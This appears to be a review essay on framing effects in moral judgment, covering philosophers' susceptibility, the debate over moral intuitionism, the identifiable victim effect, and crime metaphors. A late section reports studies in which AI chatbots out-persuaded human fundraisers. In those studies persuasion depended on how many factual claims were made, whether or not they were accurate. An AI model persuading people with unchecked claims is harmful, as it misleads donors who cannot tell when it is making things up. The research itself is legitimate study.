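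Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to reflect. They made this group wait at least 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case". The group took a median of 77 seconds over the first problem, compared with 45 seconds for the other participants, but the framing effect was no smaller.

The framing effect was also no smaller among the 62% of philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects and loss aversion, or among the 13% who claimed expertise in the subject. The second result is less secure because 13% is only about 65 people. It still casts some doubt on Mandel's suggestion that readers take "200 people" to mean "at least 200", because, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out, experts presumably know that the numbers in the problem are meant to be exact. They also cite a 2014 study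 in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did.

Defenders of expertise can reply that this was the wrong test. Training in ethics does not obviously teach anyone how much risk to take with other people's lives, and a philosopher may know all about framing without having a settled view on that question. A plain choice between killing and saving, with no gamble, would be a better test of philosophers.

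Alex Wiegmann and Joachim Horvath ran such a test in a larger comparison of expert ethicists and laypeople, which they describe in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. The simple saving/killing wording significantly affected laypeople but not ethicists, while the framing of the disease problem affected both. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on this literature, quotes their conclusion that ethicists have "a genuine advantage over laypeople with respect to some well-known biases". The advantage seems modest. Averaged across everything they tested, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Wiegmann and Horvath say it was nothing like the gap between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics.

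Another reply is that philosophers normally compare cases, publish their verdicts and hear objections from colleagues who would describe the case differently, rather than relying on first reactions to a single description. The 2026 experiment on inconsistency gives this reply some support, since ordinary people became more consistent when they saw equivalent cases together. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants had to think of the alternative description themselves, and being told to do so did not help them. The reply therefore defends the methods of philosophy better than the judgment of individual philosophers, who are as likely as other academics to be swayed when they see only one version.

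## Whether framing effects discredit moral intuitions

Philosophers often rely on intuition to support moral claims they cannot prove. Moral intuitionism is the view that a person can sometimes be justified in believing that an act is wrong just by understanding the case, without inferring it from other beliefs. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis, has used framing effects to attack this view. He defines an intuition as a strong, immediate moral belief.

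### The argument from unreliability

Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, from a 2008 paper, in five steps. In paraphrase:

1. If people form intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need support from inference.
2. Intuitions are unreliable wherever framing affects them.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
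5. In those circumstances, therefore, moral intuitions need support from inference.

The second step depends on the idea that an act cannot be right under one frame and wrong under an equivalent one. Suppose a woman reads that throwing the trolley switch will kill one person and judges it wrong, but would have judged it right if she had read that it will save five. The act and its results are the same, so one of the two verdicts is mistaken, even if nobody knows which. Philosophers who deny that moral judgments can be true or false can still accept a version of this step, in which a way of judging is unacceptable if it gives opposite verdicts on the same act.

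McDonald and colleagues stress that moral judgments can still be justified if they have support beyond intuition. But an argument for a moral conclusion usually needs a moral premise, which may rest on an intuition too. Inference helps most when people use it to check an intuition against beliefs that the same wording did not influence.

### What the meta-analysis measured

How often framing changes moral judgments is an empirical question, and McDonald and colleagues tried to answer it for valence framing. They screened 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The average effect in between-subjects experiments was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). In within-subjects experiments it was 0.67, on a scale that is not directly comparable. They also compared subgroups of the between-subjects results:

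| Comparison | Average effect (d) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Human lives at stake / no lives at stake | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / other people | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

The second row is weak evidence that framing matters just as much when no lives are at stake, because only 25 effects came from such scenarios, compared with 214 from life-and-death ones.

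The effects also vary a lot around the averages. McDonald and colleagues estimated how much the true effect differs between experiments, after allowing for chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, their estimate implies that about 95% of them lie between −0.1 and 1.1. An average of 0.50 is therefore a poor guide to how far wording would shift any particular moral judgment.

The trim-and-fill correction added 93 imputed results to the 243 real ones and lowered the average to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28). That interval overstates the precision of the estimate because it is calculated as if the imputed results were real. The researchers also noticed that published results clustered along the threshold of statistical significance. They suspected that journals had rejected weaker results, or that some scientists had adjusted their analyses until the results crossed the threshold. Trim-and-fill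 corrects only for missing studies, not for adjusted analyses.

Another reason to doubt the corrected figure is that 116 of the 243 results came from the original disease problem, for which the Many Labs replications found an effect of 0.60. If that is right, the simple average would be about 0.29 even if wording had no effect in any other scenario. This is only a rough check, because the meta-analysis gave more weight to precise results, but it suggests that trim-and-fill corrected too much. For scenarios unrelated to the disease problem, 0.22 could be about right, but only 36 results come from such scenarios.

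A more serious difficulty for Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is that the disease problem and its variants supplied 85% of the results. McDonald and colleagues' criteria exclude experiments that ask for a choice or preference instead of a moral judgment, yet participants in the disease problem say which program they would "favor". They can favor the sure program without thinking the gamble wrong. Someone who considers both programs permissible and picks a different one under each wording has been inconsistent in their preferences but has not held a false moral belief. Most of the data therefore support the argument only indirectly.

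### How many judgments the frame decides

Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support but rejects the second step of the argument. Few people think eyesight has to be perfect before they can trust it, so showing that framing sometimes affects intuitions is not enough. Critics have to show that a frame is likely enough to determine the verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong set no cut-off, but he gave a 45% probability of error as a clear case of an unjustified belief.

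To estimate the probability, Demaree-Cotton took the difference between groups in each of 30 significant framing effects. In one experiment, participants read two versions of a story in which Nick lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. The buyer was a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% judged lying to the friend worse, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concluded that the order decided the judgment of 22% of people and left 78% unaffected. Across all 30 effects, the unaffected share averaged 80%.

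As McDonald and colleagues objected, a difference between groups cannot determine this share. In the car example, it could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested the same people under both frames partly because of such uncertainty.

Demaree-Cotton's comparison with a 45% error rate, however, is harsher on intuition than necessary. When the frame changes someone's verdict, the verdict under one of the two frames is still correct. If both frames are equally common and framing changes the verdicts of 20% of people, it guarantees an error rate of only 10%. To guarantee 45% by itself, framing would have to change the verdicts of 90%.

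That is only a minimum, since people can also be wrong under both frames. For this reason, Andow (2016) warns against confusing consistency with reliability in *Reliable but not home free?* Even if the 80% figure were accurate, it would not show that 80% of intuitions are true.

Demaree-Cotton's evidence also concerns a different kind of framing from the meta-analysis, so neither can refute the other. The meta-analysis mostly covers changes of wording in questions about preference. Demaree-Cotton looked at judgments of right and wrong, and left out the disease problem because it does not ask for one. Most of her 30 effects come from changing the order of the cases, and the rest from changing who acts.

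McDonald and colleagues point out that the acceptable risk of error depends on the stakes. A 10% chance of being wrong may be tolerable in a seminar on trolleys but not in a decision to withdraw a parent's life support. McDonald, Yin and colleagues made a similar reply in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) to the philosopher Joshua May, who had argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. They disputed his estimates and argued that framing would be a problem even if those estimates were right.

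Everyday decisions may also involve several frames at once, such as the wording, the order of the options and the last case a person heard about. If each of these three had an independent 20% chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one would do so would be 49%. Demaree-Cotton raised this worry herself but knew of no research on how such frames combine.

However, the experiments use hard and unusual cases, about which people have weak opinions. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing had little or no effect on strongly held attitudes. She also mentions the intuitionist Russ Shafer-Landau, who insists that no change of wording would shake his belief that torturing a child is wrong. Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, objects more generally to applying an overall error rate to every particular moral belief.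 The wide variation in McDonald and colleagues' data supports this objection. If a person learns that wording influences verdicts on the trolley switch case, she has a reason to distrust her own verdict on it, but hardly any reason to doubt that cruelty is wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that anyone who trusts an intuition because framing effects are small already relies on an inference. Demaree-Cotton replies that ruling out a reason for doubt is different from supplying a reason to believe. An optician's test may reassure a man that his eyesight is good, but he does not infer from it that there is a tree outside his window.

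### Strength and relevance

Andow grants for the sake of argument that framing seldom reverses a moral judgment, but contends that it is still a problem because it makes intuitions stronger or weaker. Suppose John and Jane both think that it is wrong for people to claim benefits they aren't entitled to, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, they would probably design very different benefits systems. A frame that changed only the strength of their intuitions could therefore change their conclusions.

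The measurements Andow cites do not separate changes in how firmly people hold a verdict from changes in the verdict itself. In one trolley experiment, changing the order of the cases moved the average rating of opening a trapdoor under a man from 3.24 to 2.12 on a six-point scale (d = 0.74). Both averages are on the same side of the midpoint, which is consistent with people keeping their verdicts but holding them more or less firmly. But in Demaree-Cotton's figures for the same case, the share who thought the act wrong differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders, so the order probably changed many people's verdicts. The experiment was also small, with only 25 participants for each order.

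Andow suggests that philosophers could consider what an intuition favors but ignore how strong it is. This would be hard, because people may weigh intuitions without noticing. It would also give philosophers less basis for choosing between conflicting intuitions, though Andow says they could still ask whether one can be explained away.

Intuitionists can also defend their view without relying on intuitions about what to do overall. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people know intuitively which facts count for or against an act, such as having made a promise, but not what they ought to do once they have considered everything. In 2018, Andow tested whether framing affects these intuitions about what counts for or against an act. Participants rated statements such as the claim that a bystander's death counts against pushing him in front of a trolley. Changing the order of the cases, or replacing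 "Abigail" with "you", had little or no effect. But in one experiment only 72% agreed with the claim about the bystander, which is low for a supposedly self-evident claim.

Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some participants had taken "counts against" to mean "makes wrong overall". When Dabbagh repeated two of the experiments with additions to rule out that reading, agreement rose to about 90%, roughly the same as the share of people who correctly answered a simple puzzle about who was the shortest of three men.

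The result favors Ross's kind of intuitionism, but agreement does not establish truth, and the experiments did not compare "saved" with "die" wordings. The intuitions that pass the test also do little to settle what someone should do. Nearly everyone can agree that causing one death counts against throwing the switch and that preventing five deaths counts in favor of it. People disagree about how much weight each consideration has, and Andow's argument suggests that framing influences those judgments.

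### Framing effects that may be rational

José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are not mistakes. In his example of Agamemnon, each of the two descriptions of the killing brings out a real reason. A person who moves between them may be examining a hard choice from several sides. Bermúdez does not extend this defense to the disease problem, where he thinks the frame merely triggers a response.

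*Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons* (Żuradzki, 2022) suggests that people may have moral reasons to choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently. One possible reason is the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. "Will be saved" suggests that all 600 people will die without help, so the sure program rescues 200 and merely allows the others to die. "Will die" suggests that they are all still safe, so the same program may seem to inflict 400 deaths. Another possible reason is fairness, since everyone shares the same fate under the gamble, while the sure program leaves some people alive and others dead.

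Żuradzki's surveys, with 1,106 people in total, give this defense limited support. Participants rated the gambles as fairer than the sure programs. But fairness is a reason to choose the gamble under both wordings, so it cannot alone explain why people switch. In a survey of 164 people, participants also rated the gamble as significantly fairer when it was described in terms of lives saved rather than deaths, so framing affected the fairness ratings too. The distinction between doing and allowing harm could explain the switch, but participants did not rate any of the programs as significantly more likely to harm or kill people.

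Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds Bermúdez's case unconvincing for a different reason. Mandel argues that researchers have to check that the two frames are equivalent before asking whether a framing effect is rational. If the frames are not equivalent, the effect does not show that people are irrational. Frames can fail to be equivalent when, for example, the speaker's choice of words conveys extra information (information leakage).

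Another defense is that a person may have no settled preference between rescuing 200 people for certain and gambling on saving all 600. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, connect this possibility with the principle that preferences should not depend on how the options are described. If neither option is better in her view, choosing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday need not be irrational. But this defense does not help the intuitionist, because if the person has no settled view, her feeling that the sure program is right is poor evidence that it is.

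Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, rejects the view that moral judgment is easily swayed. Researchers once grouped framing with social priming, the supposed influence of things like a dirty desk on moral judgment, but priming results have largely failed to replicate. Knobe reports steady intuitions that the sure program is right in the first wording of the disease problem, that the gamble is right in the second, and that the two wordings must have the same answer. All three can persist even though they cannot all be true, much as an optical illusion persists after a person has measured the lines. If Knobe is right, intuitions are more stable than Sinnott-Armstrong's critics need them to be, but one of the three must still be false, and deciding which to give up takes reasoning.

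Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is strongest where the descriptions are equivalent, the right answer cannot depend on the wording, and a mistake would do serious harm. A family deciding about an operation for an unconscious father should not consent when told that 90% of patients survive but refuse when told that 10% die. The argument is much weaker when a description adds information or draws attention to a neglected reason. A voter who changes her mind about government aid after hearing about its cost may have learned something, though she should ask what the speaker left out.

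### Consulting an adviser before reflecting

A person who consults an adviser before thinking about a choice usually first encounters the options in the adviser's words. Her intuition may then agree with the advice because both come from the same description, and in that case the agreement is not an independent check on the advice. For example, two advisers might speak to students like those in the original disease experiment. One recommends the sure program and says that it will save 200 people, while the other recommends the gamble and says that the sure program will let 400 die. If the students responded as they did in 1981, 72% would agree with the first adviser and 78% with the second, before hearing any argument. If the effect were the size found in Many Labs, about 63% would still agree with each adviser.

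The first description may also matter after its direct effect has faded. Andow imagines a student whose timetable always puts a class on climate change right after one on reproductive ethics. If the order weakens her intuitions about future generations in class, it could influence which objections she takes seriously, what she writes about and eventually what she believes. This is a conjecture, but it applies equally to someone who spends an hour discussing a family decision with a chatbot that framed it a particular way at the start.

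If she forms a view before asking for advice, she can compare it with the adviser's answer. Her view will have a frame too, because she has to describe the choice to herself somehow, but the adviser will not have chosen that frame. If she has already heard the adviser's version, she can describe the same options in different but equivalent words and read the two descriptions together. If her verdict changes with the wording, she needs a reason for her choice that she would accept under either description.

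## Identified victims, statistics and large numbers

A story about one hungry girl and a report on millions of hungry people are not equivalent frames, so a donor who gives more after reading the story has not necessarily contradicted herself. Her larger donation is still hard to reconcile with the belief that every life counts equally.

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more to a specific victim than to unidentified ones. Psychologists long regarded it as a classic finding, but large recent experiments have failed to reproduce it.

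### The Rokia experiments

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for a survey about technology. Along with the money, in one-dollar bills, each person received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give any of it to the charity Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other gave statistics about hunger in Africa. Half the participants first read a brief lesson, which explained that people usually react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The average donations were:

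| Letter | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

Without the lesson, Rokia's letter raised more than twice as much as the statistics, a gap of nearly 0.9 in Cohen's d. The lesson removed most of the gap, but only by halving the gifts to her. Small and colleagues point out that nobody can say what the correct donation is. Any mistake therefore lies in the inconsistency, not in giving Rokia too much or the others too little. By that standard the lesson worked, but it also reduced the charity's income by about a third, as the average gift across the two letters fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

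Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to specific victims. To check, the researchers taught 99 people either that people react more strongly to specific victims or, equivalently, that they react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference. In a third experiment, with 159 people, Rokia's letter raised $2.38 per person and the statistics raised $1.14. A letter containing both raised $1.43, so adding the relevant statistics to her story reduced giving.

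Small and colleagues conclude that people give to a single child out of sympathy, which deliberation weakens, and that statistics arouse too little sympathy for deliberation to change much. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence on donations. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings correlated most strongly with donations among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people per group, chance could easily have produced that difference.

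In a fourth experiment, 165 people either solved arithmetic problems or described their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading a letter. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia. But no group skipped both tasks, so calculating may have reduced generosity or dwelling on feelings may have increased it.

### Being specific, being vivid and being alone

The letter about Rokia differed from the statistics in that it concerned a particular child, included her picture and story, and focused readers' attention on one person instead of millions. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tried to isolate the first difference by making a recipient specific without revealing anything about them.

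In a laboratory experiment, 76 students received $10 each, and half of them then lost it in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with a student who had lost. Some drew their partner's number just before deciding how much to share, and others drew it just afterwards. Nobody learned who the partner was. The average gift was $3.42 when the partner had already been drawn and $2.12 when the partner had not. The researchers assigned whole sessions of about ten people to one version or the other, so the result rests on roughly eight sessions. A statistical test that treats all the students as independent therefore probably overstates the strength of the result.

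In a second experiment, researchers asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate to Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for families in need. Every letter described the same four families. Some people read that the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and others that it would choose later. The average gift was $2.93 in the first case and $2.33 in the second, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. This comes close to a pure framing effect, since the candidates and the house were the same. But a donor might reasonably have more confidence in a project once the charity has chosen a family.

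In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested separately how the number of victims and identifying details affect giving. They asked Israeli students to contribute to an expensive treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. Showing students names, ages and pictures increased contributions for the single child but not for the group. If that result is right, a charity gains little by identifying each child in a group of eight, and the effect of Rokia's story depends on it being about only one child.

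### Larger studies find almost nothing

In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or about 0.10 in Cohen's d. In one of the largest studies, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies, found signs of publication bias and estimated the correlation at 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

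Maier, Wong and Feldman also ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia study and found no effect. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists it as a failure in the entry *Sympathy and callousness*. The margin of error excludes any effect above about 0.11 in Cohen's d, roughly an eighth of the original effect.

Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, repeated the experiment with one or eight sick children and analysed answers from 1,835 Americans. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and chose how much to give. Naming and picturing the children did not increase donations, nor did presenting one child instead of eight, and combining the two had no additional effect. Identification affected donations only when the children were described as foreign. Those described as Russian received less than those described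 as American (d = 0.24), although the photographs were the same.

Defenders of the effect can point out that both replications used imaginary money, while the people who read about Rokia had cash in their hands. This may partly explain why the effect disappeared, because people who give up nothing may offer a generous sum to anyone and leave no room for a named child to attract more. In the Majumder experiment the average offer was about $3 out of $5, and about 36% of people in one group offered the full amount. Imaginary money cannot be the whole explanation, because Kogut and Ritov had reported their effect in an experiment with hypothetical money too. The $5 cap may also have contributed, since the Israeli students could name any sum.

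The use of online participants is a less convincing explanation, because the Many Labs project found that the framing effect in the disease problem was about as large online as in laboratories. People who take surveys at home do respond to how a problem is described. The remaining possibility is that the effect requires real cash and perhaps a fundraiser nearby. A large preregistered experiment under those conditions could settle the question. On present evidence, the effect is close to zero for hypothetical gifts and uncertain for real ones.

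An experiment with PayPal users casts doubt on the broader idea that numbers discourage donors. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *New research could help nonprofits attract millions online donors* describes how users from a sample of 1.4 million were shown one-line descriptions of an anti-poverty charity and could add $1 to a purchase. Some lines described the charity's work in words, and others gave figures, such as the number of people who would get safe water for a year. The lines with figures were nearly 60% more effective. No line named a victim, so the experiment did not test the identifiable victim effect. But it shows the importance of separating statistics about the size of a problem, like those compared with Rokia's story, from statistics about what a gift will achieve.

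### Numbing and proportion

Psychic numbing is a decline in feeling or concern per life as the number of lives at risk grows. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic uses it to explain why people who make extraordinary efforts to rescue one person in distress ignore genocide. In a related effect called proportion dominance, people value saving a fixed number of lives less when those lives are a smaller share of the total at risk. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported in 1997 that people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 (41%) to saving 4,500 out of 250,000 (1.8%).

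Prospect theory's curved value function predicts this preference. With the typical exponent of 0.88, and ignoring loss aversion, reducing deaths from 11,000 to 6,500 is worth about 1,330 units of subjective value, while reducing them from 250,000 to 245,500 is worth about 890. Saving 4,500 people therefore counts for a third less in the larger disaster. The exponent comes from gambles over money, so the calculation only illustrates the mechanism.

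The two cases differ in their facts, not just their wording, because far more people die in the larger disaster. The moral question is whether those other deaths make saving the 4,500 less valuable. It is hard to see why they should, since each person saved has as much to lose in either case.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, in *Numbing or sensitization?*, attempted to replicate two of the 1997 studies, and Majumder and colleagues cite their results as a reason for caution about the original finding. Another experiment suggests that the effect may depend on whether people consider themselves environmentalists. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, asked 181 students to help replace 450 breeding platforms for wood storks after a hurricane. Some read that the population was 1,100 and others that it was 25,000, the same proportions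 as in the 1997 study. Students who did not call themselves environmentalists said they would give $14.46 on average for the smaller population and $9.49 for the larger. Environmentalists offered $18.08 and $19.00 respectively.

The contrast between the two groups was statistically significant for offers to volunteer but not for these hypothetical donations. The contrast may mean that people who already care about a cause rely less on how an appeal presents it. A donor could also justify a lower offer in this case, because helping 2% of a species may not save the species, whereas rescuing 2% of the people in a disaster saves those people.

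Compassion fade is a stronger claim than numbing. A numbed donor might give $5 for one child and $6 for eight, so concern per child falls while the total rises. In compassion fade, the total falls too. Markowitz and colleagues describe several possible causes: groups are harder to picture than individuals, a small contribution to a huge problem can seem pointless, and people may suppress their feelings in advance to avoid being overwhelmed. The last idea fits an experiment in which only people who were good at controlling their emotions felt more sympathy for one victim than for eight.

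A 2019 meta-analysis of 41 studies by Butts and colleagues found that larger groups of victims attracted less help. Majumder and colleagues found no such decline in their replication, but their participants still gave almost no weight to each additional child, offering about as much for eight dying children as for one.

### When donors compare appeals

In most of these experiments, each person saw only one appeal. Without a comparison, it is hard to judge whether eight sick children is many or few, but most people agree that the size of a group should matter once they notice it. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) reviews studies that let people compare. In one, people who considered both options were willing to donate twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100, but the number made no difference to people who saw only one option. In a 2021 study by Arvid Erlandsson, people who compared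 appeals preferred helping several unidentified victims to helping one identified victim. Garinther and colleagues found in 2022 that people who saw several appeals, together or one after another, gave more to larger groups.

Meier looked for compassion fade in real donations, using more than 60,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors browsing the site see many campaigns in a grid. After allowing for each campaign's category and the content of its description, Meier found that showing more people in the main picture either made no difference to the money raised or increased it, depending on the analysis. This is evidence against compassion fade in at least one real market.

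It does not show that comparison is the cause. Nobody assigned the pictures at random, and a donor who follows a link from a friend may see only one campaign. The number of people in a picture also often differs from the number who will benefit; for example, a campaign for a whole village might show one child.

Comparing options also reduces framing effects more generally, but it does not always make people more generous. When Small and colleagues put Rokia and the statistics in one letter, donors gave less than those who read about Rokia alone. The combined letter mainly reminded donors of everyone their money would not reach, and gave them no choice between helping one child and helping many.

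### Appeals and images made by AI

Charities already use AI to write appeals, and several experiments have measured the effect on real donations. In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (2025), White, Allen and colleagues asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate as one of the most effective charities. A conversation with a chatbot that tailored its arguments to the person increased gifts to the foundation by 46.6% compared with an unrelated conversation. A fixed AI-written message increased them by 28.7%. The extra money came out of the favourite charity's share, so the chatbot redirected giving but did not necessarily increase it.

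The conversation may have worked better because it was personal, but it also gave the AI more chances to supply information and answer objections. A later account of the experiment, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, places less emphasis on personalisation and attributes the effect to compelling evidence. Other results on personalisation are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested short social media posts for cancer charities on about 1,300 people in two preregistered experiments. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion increased donations in the second experiment but not in the first. In both, AI-written posts raised slightly more than human-written ones, for example 14.2% of a ten-cent bonus per post compared with 12.7%.

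AI had a much larger advantage over professional fundraisers in live text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had an unrelated conversation, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither type of fundraising conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

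The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Its success therefore fits the PayPal result better than the idea that donors respond mainly to a child's story, although nobody tested a version that told one. Fact-heavy appeals are also risky, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments on political issues that persuasion depended on how many factual claims a speaker made, whether or not they were accurate, and that people could hardly tell when a speaker was making things up.

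In an experiment reported in *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found that fundraising letters increased donations by similar amounts whether people or AI had written them. The increase disappeared when the letter disclosed that AI had been involved, even if a person had written it and AI had only edited it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, such labels did not reduce how persuasive AI messages were. Charity may be different because donors who feel moved by a letter want to believe that somebody meant it.

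An AI-generated picture of a starving child is vivid but, unlike a photograph of Rokia, does not show a real child. A report from the University of East Anglia examined 171 AI-generated images and more than 400 public comments on campaigns by 17 organisations, including Amnesty International and WWF. Nearly 70% of the images looked like photographs, and the most common theme was poverty, often with children. Fewer than 20% of the comments discussed the cause, while many more discussed the ethics of using AI or the quality of the picture. Captions disclosing the use of AI did not prevent a backlash.

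Charities have a legitimate reason to use AI-generated images, which spare real victims from posing in their worst moments. The comments come from people who chose to speak up, and they do not show whether donations fell. In a survey described in *Wise Giving Wednesday*, a post by the charity monitor Give.org, 55% of participants said that AI-generated images would discourage them from giving if no staff member had checked the appeal for accuracy. These participants were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do inaccurately.

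### Do language models favour identified victims?

An AI adviser may also respond to victims differently when it recommends where money should go. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, adapted the Rokia experiments for 16 language models and collected 51,955 answers. In the basic test, models divided up a hypothetical $5. Across all the models, identified victims received $4.06 on average and statistical victims $3.79, a difference of d = 0.22. The average conceals large disagreements:

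| Model | Identified victim | Statistical victims | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the identified victim, and two gave significantly less. Raiyan describes the overall effect as about twice the human one, but d is a poor basis for that comparison. It divides the difference by the spread of the answers, and a model's answers to a repeated question may hardly vary. For Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of five cents produces a d of −0.30. Measured more informatively in dollars, some models have a substantial preference, while people in large studies have almost none.

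Training may be part of the reason. The version of LLaMA 3 70B that Meta trained to follow instructions showed a much larger effect (1.38) than the version without that training (0.47). Raiyan suggests that human raters reward warm, emotionally responsive answers, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

Asking the models to reason did not reliably reduce the identifiable victim effect. In a separate experiment, telling them to think step by step raised it from 0.15 to 0.41, while telling them to consider lives saved per dollar removed it. Teaching the models about the effect increased it, because they gave the identified victim as much as before but gave statistical victims 18 cents less. Raiyan likens this to the human result, but Small and colleagues found that the lesson reduced people's gifts to Rokia, the identified victim, without changing their gifts to statistical victims.

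The models also showed compassion fade. They allocated $3.29 on average when one person needed help and $2.38 when three million did. Their preference for identified victims weakened but persisted when they compared identified and statistical victims directly. Given $5 to divide between Rokia and a fund for statistical victims, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to the fund, and kept the rest. All these figures come from the models' text, and no donor acted on them. But a person who asks a chatbot how much to give to famine relief could receive a lower figure than someone who asks about helping one child.

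## Labels, euphemisms and metaphors

A speaker can change how an act sounds by replacing a word or two. Soldiers can "neutralize" an enemy or "kill" him, and a prisoner can undergo "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". The terms in such pairs seldom mean exactly the same thing, so they are rarely equivalence frames. This makes it harder to tell whether someone who judges them differently has made a mistake.

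### Crime as a beast or a virus

Much of the debate about single words concerns a metaphor for crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighborhood, and the other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. The rest of the report was the same for everyone and consisted mostly of figures, such as a rise from 330 murders in 2004 to more than 500 in 2007. The students then wrote what they thought Addison should do to reduce crime.

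The researchers had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. If people reason about crime by analogy, "beast" should make them favor police and prisons, and "virus" should make them favor remedies for causes such as poverty. The students' answers fitted this prediction. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus (Cohen's d of about 0.42).

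In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the two versions differed only in the word "beast" or "virus". Among people who read "beast", 71% proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Many people had just suggested hiring more police, which could mean either punishment or prevention. When the researchers reclassified those answers by what each person thought police officers were for, the shares fell to 59% and 37%.

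When students were asked to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 3% chose the metaphor, and most chose the crime figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe the influence as covert, although many readers apparently notice the metaphor without thinking that it matters. In later experiments, about 65% of people could recall the metaphor or a close synonym, and their choices followed it no more closely than the choices of people who could not.

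The descriptions of crime as a "beast" or a "virus" are emphasis frames, so a reader who takes "virus" as a hint that crime has a treatable cause is not being inconsistent. The question was also about what would reduce crime rather than what would be right, although choosing between punishment and social reform clearly has a moral side.

### The failed replications and the reply

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments that included a neutral version for comparison ("Crime is a problem"). The researchers suspected that other phrases in the one-word version, such as "defense systems have weakened", supported both metaphors, so they gave some participants a text without those phrases. Participants ranked five policies instead of proposing their own. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had used the same list in *Natural Language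 Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) and had again found an effect.

Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. Three of the experiments had only about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. In the fourth, 53% of people who read "beast" made an enforcement policy their first choice, compared with 55% of those who read "virus" and 56% of those who read "problem". The margin of error excludes anything close to the 18-point shift found in 2011.

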